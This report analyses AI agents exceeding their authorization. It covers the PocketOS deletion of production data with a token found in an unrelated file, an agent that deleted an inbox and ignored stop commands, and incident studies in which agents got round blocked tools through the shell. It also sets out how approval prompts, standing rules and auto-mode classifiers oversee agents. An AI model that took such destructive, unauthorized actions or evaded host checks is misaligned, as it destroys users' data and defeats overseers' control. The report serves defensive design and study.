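1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match.
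2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a storage disk.
3. It searched for a token that would let it reach Railway and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single volumeDelete request containing the token and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production (live) data and its backups.

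The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model's explanation of its action is plausible text rather than a record of what caused the action. The deletion request is much better evidence, and Railway has confirmed it.

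The agent's explanation also quotes a rule against destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. This is narrower than most retellings suggest. Git keeps the history of a project's code, and a web request to a cloud host isn't a git command, so the rule as written didn't cover this deletion. A sensible employee would apply it to a production database anyway, but a developer who writes rules for an agent has to foresee the kinds of damage it could do.

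### How much data came back

About 30 hours after the deletion, when Crane wrote his post, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. He spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some customers couldn't find records for people who were arriving to pick up cars.

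Some press accounts are out of date. Techzine, for example, reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post by Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data".

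Both statements come from the companies involved. Full recovery is still very likely, because Crane had complained loudly and in detail two days earlier and would have had good reason to complain again if bookings were still missing.

The recovered copy came from "disaster backups", which Railway stores off-site even for customers who have configured no backups. Abdelwahab said the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Crane's belief that they were gone was reasonable, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

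Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. However, the recovery came about two days after Crane publicly alerted Cooper, which he had done within ten minutes of the deletion. PocketOS probably lost no data permanently, but it and its customers lost a weekend's work.

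### What each party could have done

| Party | What it could have done | What it said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model) | Train the model to ask before a deletion nobody requested | No statement in the press reports by 30 April | Nothing reported |
| Cursor (host) | Hold the command until the user approved it | No statement in the press reports by 30 April | Nothing reported |
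| Railway (service) | Delay deletions through its API; make narrow tokens the obvious choice | A "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token had used an old route | All deletions now wait 48 hours; it promised to review how customers choose tokens |
| PocketOS (application developer and user) | Keep the token away from the agent; keep a recent backup elsewhere | Cursor and Railway had failed | Nothing reported about its own setup |

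Anthropic could have made the mistake less likely but couldn't have ruled it out, and it had no control over what the token allowed. Crane left the question of the model provider's responsibility for a later post.

Cursor was in the best position to ask for approval, because it had the exact command before anything left the developer's machine. An approval prompt would have shown the word "volumeDelete", and a developer who hadn't asked for a deletion would probably have refused. The prompt would also have shown an identifier that began "3d2c42fb", which doesn't reveal that the disk was in production.

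The biggest gap in Crane's account is that he doesn't mention whether Cursor was supposed to ask for approval before running commands, or whether someone at PocketOS had turned that off. If the prompts were off, much of the responsibility he assigns to Cursor moves to his own company. If they were on and the command ran anyway, Cursor's approval step failed. He does cite Cursor's advertised guardrails against destroying production systems, as well as a December 2025 case in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug after an agent ran commands despite the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

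Cursor's defaults might not have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the safeguards of six coding agents. For Cursor, it lists no default filter on shell commands (text commands to the operating system), and a sandbox that limits which files a command can reach. Limiting file access doesn't stop a command from sending a request that deletes a disk at another company.

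Railway had a clear warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, a customer with two volumes attached to one database deleted the wrong one through the same API call. The customer asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions in the dashboard, and that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The post doesn't mention an agent. The missing safeguard already put human users at risk, so Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" describes only part of what went wrong.

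Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane claims every Railway token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and says this token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the right choice obvious.

Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have prevented the deletion. Apart from a login method meant for third-party apps, the token types Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there. Crane needed to manage web domains, probably in production. A token restricted to the production environment could still have deleted the production disk unless Railway also limited which operations the token could perform, which is what Crane asked for.

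### Advisory prompts and the founder's own part

Crane's main argument is that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He wants enforcement in the API, the token system and the code that carries out destructive operations. He lists five minimum conditions for any company that invites agents to use an interface with destructive operations:

- a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself
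- tokens limited by operation, environment and resource
- backups stored away from the data they protect
- published commitments on recovery
- some safeguard besides the system prompt

He is right about system prompts, but his first condition is harder to meet than it looks. He suggests, for example, making the caller type the volume's name, but an agent can look that up and type it. He also suggests confirmation by email, which works only if the agent can't read the mailbox. According to Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, warnings in database tools have included the option that turns them off, and agents have used it. Prisma, which makes such a tool, cites a request to change one field that ended with 87 dropped tables. Its software now refuses the most destructive commands from agents until a human explicitly consents. This is an improvement, but it works only when the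 software detects the agent.

Crane's critics reply that he made the deletion possible. A reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete a volume. After sungkhum raised the incident in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another user answered that customers would be fine if they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access to production.

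This criticism is only partly fair when it comes to the token. Crane didn't give it to the agent for this task, and he says he didn't know the token could delete anything. But an agent that can search a developer's files can use any credential in them, so a company has to treat every stored token as part of the agent's authorization, which PocketOS hadn't done.

The critics are right about the backup. A recent copy with another provider would have reduced the incident to an inconvenience, and keeping one was sound advice long before anyone used agents. Railway's documentation included the relevant warning, although a customer could easily miss it. This does not excuse Railway's interface, because a safeguard in the service would have protected careless customers too.

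### Delay at the service

Railway extended its 48-hour delay instead of adopting Crane's first condition, which was to require confirmation for every deletion through its API. It probably chose this because many API requests come from scripts that release software automatically, with nobody present to confirm. A delay lets those scripts keep running and gives a person time to object.

Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how the delay works. To delete a volume in the dashboard, a user must be an administrator and pass a second login check if the account has one. Railway then marks the volume for deletion, emails the administrators and waits. If someone cancels, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it destroys the data when the delay ends.

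The code in that post also shows the weakness, because a deletion waited only if the request asked for a delay and included details of the user and the change. If anything was missing, the deletion ran at once. Under MCP's cautious defaults, by contrast, a missing label counts as a sign of danger.

Under the new rule, the agent's request would probably still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane could have undone the deletion himself within minutes. This protects against unintended deletions better than an approval prompt does, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing "3d2c42fb" in advance.

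A 48-hour deletion delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that is closed at weekends could lose a disk it rarely uses before anyone reads the email. The published code also accepts a signal that ends the delay early, and Railway has to make sure that the tokens agents find can't be used to send it. A customer who needs to erase data immediately, for example after storing a secret by mistake, needs another way to do it.

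The delay also covers only what Railway itself deletes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database by running a command inside it asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply called these "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS's agent had deleted a disk through Railway, which has safeguards for that. An agent with the database password could do the same damage without calling Railway's API. Railway now documents an optional archive of database changes, stored in a separate bucket, which lets customers restore data to a chosen moment. A customer who had already switched it on would be able to recover from such a command.

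Railway also wants agents to use its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. These tools restrict an agent only while it uses them, and the agent at PocketOS sent its request directly to the API. Abdelwahab's claim that this approach makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

Two months earlier, an agent had deleted email from the account of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a second-hand account that quotes her posts, dates the deletion to 23 February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

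The agent began deleting emails from her real inbox. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it continued. She had to run to the Mac mini it was working on to stop it. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

The likely cause is the size of the real inbox. A model has no memory between steps, so at each step the host sends it a text with the user's instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. That text has a maximum length. If the limit is 150,000 words and an average email takes 300, a test inbox of 100 messages would fit easily at 30,000 words, but an inbox of 5,000 would need 1.5 million.

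When the text grows too long, the host replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. The older part usually includes the user's instruction. If the summary keeps "the user wants to clear out unimportant mail" but omits "wait for her word", the model continues without that rule, and deleting the mail looks like the task.

Like the apology at PocketOS, the agent's reply to Yue is poor evidence of the cause. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", which seems to contradict the explanation above. But her question had just put the instruction back into the text, so the answer can't show whether it was there when the deletions began.

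An approval step in the host's code would have survived compaction, because the host would store the rule as a setting outside the text it shortens. Yue also wouldn't have needed to do anything to stop the agent, because the host wouldn't run an action without approval.

Stopping an agent by hand is a poor substitute for approval beforehand, because a deletion can finish so quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

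Asking Yue about each message would have produced hundreds of prompts. The host could instead have shown her one list and deleted only the messages on the version she approved. Read-only access to the mail account would have been an even simpler protection.

### How typical these cases are

Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether such incidents are isolated. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files on users' own machines. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's public issue pages and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

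Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage. Among the harm and attack reports where it was clear whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

The researchers then sorted the causes, and a report could have several:

| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| The host's safeguards | 218 | 75% |
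| The model | 168 | 58% |
| Review by the user | 105 | 36% |
| – Approved automatically | 80 | 28% |
| – Uninformative prompt | 31 | 11% |

In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, usually to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, there was a prompt but it told the user too little. The 105 is therefore not a count of people who saw a prompt and decided badly. Missing approval is more common in this collection than misleading approval.

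The second problem is still serious because some prompts don't make clear what the user is approving. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever code that file contains. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. The prompt showed a dense script and included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", which edits files in place. Accepting creates a standing rule that could cover edits to quite different files.

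Some approval prompts would be hard for anyone to judge. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats an unescaped "~" as shorthand for that directory. If asked, the user might well have approved the command, since it appeared to name the right file.

The largest group, failures of the host's safeguards, includes 77 reports in which the agent could get around a rule by using the shell. If the host blocks its own delete tool, the agent can run "rm", and if the host blocks "rm", the agent can delete the file with a short Python program. So requiring approval for one named tool would not have protected Yue if her agent had another way to reach the mail.

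The study doesn't cover PocketOS because the incident happened later and the damage was at a cloud service. The incident still resembles 50 reports in which a model understood its task but went beyond it. Yue's case resembles 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the agent's text. The researchers note that a better model alone can't fix this. In 38 reports the model ignored an instruction, so losing an instruction is one cause of disobedience but not the most common.

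These numbers are counts of reported incidents, not failure rates. Users don't open GitHub issues when an approval prompt prevents harm, so the collection can't show how many sessions went well or how many deletions users refused. Claude Code has the most reports, 97, but this may only mean that it has many users and a busy issue page.

Zhong and colleagues conclude, much as Railway did, that people should review real effects and be able to undo them. Their experimental system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file. In their own tests on 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before while asking the user fewer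 questions. This looks promising for local files, but YoloFS couldn't have held back a request to Railway, because changes have to be staged where they take effect.

### One run in five

A collection of failures can't show how often agents exceed their instructions, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, built an experiment. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* opens with an imagined user, Emily, whose request is almost the same as Yue's. She asks for suggestions about her inbox, and the agent archives and deletes some of the messages. The emails turn out to be worthless, so most safety tests would count this run as harmless, but the researchers count it as a failure because Emily never allowed the agent to archive or delete them.

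They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to healthcare. Each task has an instruction, criteria for finishing it and a list of actions the user didn't authorize. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. Four models attempted every task once at each of two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

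The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures such as a vague request led to more overreach (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%). Defending only against prompt injection would therefore miss much of the overreach.

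Zhang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often agents exceed their authorization in everyday use, though they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect it to happen in one. They built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and added a pressure to each. They also deliberately used no access control to block the unauthorized action. The 19.2% rate is therefore useful for comparing agents under these conditions, but not for predicting what will happen in a particular office.

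The figure could also be too low. The researchers counted only the unauthorized actions on each task's list, so they missed any others. Runs lasted about five minutes at most, too short for some problems that long sessions cause. A model judged the results, although it agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

The researchers found that agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Agents overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The researchers describe this only as an association. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to see, in which case asking would explain little of the difference.

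Even if asking does help, an overreach rate of 14.0% is high for runs in which the agent had consulted the user. Another model played the user. It was always available and was told to refuse every unauthorized action the agent proposed, whereas a real user would be slower and would sometimes approve one by mistake. Given those instructions, the remaining overreach probably came mostly from actions the agent never asked about or took despite a refusal. An enforced approval step could have blocked both kinds of action until the user agreed.

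## Permission modes compared: what user studies found

An approval step protects users only if they refuse the actions that shouldn't run. In the experiment where agents overreached in one run in five, a model instructed to refuse every unauthorized action played the user. Real people did much worse in studies from 2026, approving between about a quarter and 86% of the actions they should have refused, depending partly on what they saw before deciding.

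### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, both let the user choose who decides whether an action may run.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves each action | Manual mode asks before commands and file changes | Codex asks when it needs to leave its sandbox |
| Standing rules | Rules that allow or block particular tools and commands | A trusted set of commands that run without a prompt |
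| Automatic review | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| No approval | bypassPermissions mode | Full access, with the approval policy set to "never" |

Users can combine these arrangements. They can switch modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut, according to *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation. Anthropic adds that a rule denying a command still blocks it in bypassPermissions mode. A developer can therefore forbid one dangerous command and skip the prompts for everything else.

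Before automatic review became common, many users had already stopped approving each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules, such as those allowing every Python command, were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

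Auto mode changes who makes the decision. Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches", meaning a few abandoned lines of work on their own laptop. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server and proposes a command that deletes every branch matching a pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this example from the company's own incident log. The review works as follows:

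1. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without review. A shell command needs review unless a narrow standing rule already allows it. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules.
2. A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, gives a quick yes or no. Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the command, the classifier examines it again and reasons about it before deciding.
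4. It blocks the deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If the agent is running with nobody present, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for its proposed action. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer for a similar reason. It explains that the main agent is trying to complete the task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

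Codex uses its reviewer more narrowly. Auto-review handles only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as requests to leave the sandbox or call a tool whose annotations require approval. According to OpenAI, the user must still grant permission to control a desktop application.

The two companies also chose different defaults. By default, OpenAI's Codex sends approval prompts to the user. When Anthropic launched auto mode, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users who keep this default therefore leave most approval decisions to Anthropic's classifier.

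### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. It infers that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of requests if 99% were safe. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

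Anthropic measured careless approval by showing 1,053 paid professional testers a clearly dangerous command and counting how many refused it. The testers thought they were taking part in a general coding study. The command appeared in one permission prompt partway through each session and never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

| Result | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode blocked it | 137 |
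| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention caused by repeated requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer protecting a company's database. Anthropic also designed the study and benefits from the result. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

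Auto mode's own error rate depends heavily on the test:

| What Anthropic tested | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions from employees' sessions | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% missed |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |

The first row matters most for overreach, but it is the least precise. It covers only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, but the classifier sometimes treated such a remark as permission. Anthropic found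 no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

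In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs attempted prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

For everyday coding, the evidence favours automatic review over a tired user who approves prompts without reading them, but it doesn't show that automatic review is better than a user who reads each command. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who read each one, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

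Users' attention may be better spent on reviewing whole plans than individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected many of those plans because they wanted a different approach, not because the plans were dangerous. Even so, they evidently read plans and have opinions about them.

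### Proposals from researchers and the products people use

Michael and Roesner's survey covers options other than prompts and automatic review. They chose 21 systems from an initial pool of 30, of which eight had passed peer review, and sorted them by how a user states a permission, how the system turns that into an internal rule, and how it enforces the rule.

Take a user who wants an agent to send passport details only to airlines. Three qualities would help:

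- **Little effort.** The user can write the wish in ordinary language, or the system infers it. Twelve of the 21 systems aim for this.
- **A precise rule.** The system has an exact definition of passport data and of who may receive it. Eleven base their rules on formal methods of this kind.
- **Predictable enforcement.** Ordinary code, or the user, checks each action, so the result doesn't depend on how a model reads the rule that day. Twelve have this.

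None of the 21 combines all three. Combining them is hard because ordinary language is easy to write but difficult to make exact. If a model translates "only airlines" into a rule, it has to decide whether a travel agency that sells flights counts. The user may never see that decision, and if it differs from what the user meant, even perfect enforcement would apply the wrong rule.

The five commercial agents mostly avoid the problem by asking the user every time or letting a model decide. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users had to rely on the model's training to ask for approval and on OpenAI's other safeguards. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they couldn't withdraw access to a folder from within the app. A new session started without that access, but reopening the old session restored it. Codex had a visible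 switch for automatic review, but it applied to every tool in the session.

They also repeated their test of Claude's "Needs approval" setting, and at least three times in June and July 2026 Claude created an email draft without an approval prompt. They reported this to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft is fairly harmless, but a user who has chosen "Needs approval" can't tell which later actions will also run without a prompt.

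The survey compares designs without testing how people use them, so it can't show which design protects users best.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules seem like a good way to reduce approval fatigue, because a user can decide once, while calm, that an agent may never read private messages, and doesn't have to decide again when busy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software.

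All participants supervised the same simulated agent through one day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were required for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. One group of 34 approved or refused each action. In a second group of 44, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant to decide. The third group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

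People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with automatic review blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group. The 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

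The main reason is that most of the rules only required the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and they usually agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
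|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The percentages are the share of prompts that participants approved. They make standing rules look slightly worse than they were, because the most cautious participants had chosen "never" and received no prompts for that category. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if none of the 15 automatic actions had run, participants with standing rules would still have let through 54% of all overreach, compared with 40% under per-action approval.

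People may have approved more after choosing "ask" because they felt they had already taken precautions, but Yan's study didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, which is worrying because users who feel in control have little reason to change their settings.

Participants chose some of the "ask" rules because the categories were broad. A person who chooses "never" for spending can't get the airport ride, and "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for reading private information, which the agent didn't need to do at any point in the day. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, though it gave them little protection.

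Not all of these approvals were clearly mistakes. Someone who sees "$12 travel insurance" and accepts has arguably extended the task, and calling the airport is the kind of initiative many people want from an assistant. Approving the permanent deletion of a work file is harder to defend. The study measures whether people accept actions they didn't request, not whether those actions cause harm.

Participants took about 11 minutes on average to finish the study, including the questionnaires, and the simulated day involved no real money or messages. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rule group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 participants from the original randomized sample, the difference between standing rules and per-action approval was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

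Standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. They didn't reliably save time, because participants had to set the rules first, but a longer trial might show that they do.

In real products, a host also has to work out which rule covers each tool. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it on developers' tool descriptions. When the rule was "never", the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category. A user who forbids deletion could therefore still lose files to a tool the host misclassified.

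Automatic review that finds every problem can still lose nearly half of its benefit if it passes each one to the user. Yan's model identified all seven overreach actions, but participants then approved 46% of them. Claude Code's auto mode avoids some of this loss by blocking the action first and letting the agent look for an alternative, although the agent may still ask the user for permission.

### What the prompt lets the user see

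In Yan's study, the prompt described the action plainly, including the amount or recipient. But a description of the action often leaves out the important fact. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and some steps later the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the filename looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private.

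Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge requests of this kind. Each person used one of four interfaces and judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Interface | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
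| Exact action | The tool's exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The user's original instruction and every earlier event as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the ledger includes the user's exact instruction, the names of the file and recipient, and a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, linked to the recorded events that support it. The ledger doesn't label the request as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the instruction.

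Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points from the first interface to the last. The interfaces before the ledger accounted for 22.5 of those points by adding information. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of better organization. After adjustment, the ledger had 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With 20 people per interface, the study can't establish that the ledger is better.

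When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

A clear summary also carries a new risk that the user will believe it when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which a better display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but raised their false confidence. They recommend testing whether reviewers notice an incorrect summary, which their own study didn't do.

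An automatic gate can also use the record behind the ledger to block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with simulated tasks and two small models, such a gate reduced the unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 52 to six in 120 runs. Completed safe tasks fell only from 104 to 100. But when part of the event record was missing and the system blocked any action it couldn't assess, only 76.7% of safe tasks were completed.

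### The same rates in 1,000 requests

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' user study were unsafe, whereas in ordinary work nearly all requests are probably safe. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests, of which ten are unsafe. If people approved at the same rates as in the study, the result would be:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved, of 10 | Safe requests refused, of 990 |
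|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 5.5 | 83 |
| Exact action | 4.3 | 99 |
| Chronological log | 3.3 | 124 |
| Consent ledger | 2.4 | 140 |

Replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions, but also 58 more safe ones. It would add roughly 4.7 hours of reviewing time, assuming each decision took the median time. The change would be well worth making if the unsafe actions would delete customer databases, but not if they would misfile a draft. With either interface, only about one refusal in twenty would stop an unsafe action.

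These numbers almost certainly don't predict what would happen in a real company. Participants who find a problem in every second request have good reason to keep looking. If only one request in 100 is unsafe, people will probably become less suspicious, refuse fewer safe requests and approve more unsafe ones. Anthropic's 97% approval rate supports this, since it means 30 refusals per 1,000 prompts, while the study's rates for a conventional prompt imply about 87.

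Auto mode looks far better in the same calculation. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, it would allow about two of the ten unsafe actions and block four safe ones. But Anthropic measured those rates on coding commands, many of which are obviously dangerous. A classifier that receives only the user's messages and the tool calls might also miss what report.csv contains. Nobody has yet published a test comparing people with an automatic reviewer on the same everyday requests, with unsafe ones as rare as they are in practice.

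### What developers say about their own approvals

Developers' accounts help explain why they approve so much. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the detailed questions about permission requests.

About half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third (33.6%) said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Because these are self-reports, actual reading is probably less careful. A third also said they had become less careful over time.

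Users do check some requests more closely than others. In all, 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, while 23.4% would never let an agent delete anything. People seem to focus on actions they recognize as dangerous, which works only if the prompt makes the danger recognizable.

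Work pressure also affects approval. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool, and another described shipping unread code because it was due in three hours. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval shouldn't count as a lasting preference. A user who approves 40 similar commands on a deadline may want the host to allow the next one, or may have stopped reading.

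Yan proposes that a host look for patterns in a user's decisions and offer a narrower standing rule, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient. Requiring the user to confirm the rule is an important protection, but a tired user may accept it as quickly as they approved the earlier messages, so the host would do better to offer the rule after the work is finished.

These problems are older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 research by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, who found that people almost automatically accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users noticed or understood the permissions shown when they installed an app. A year later, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt showed that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

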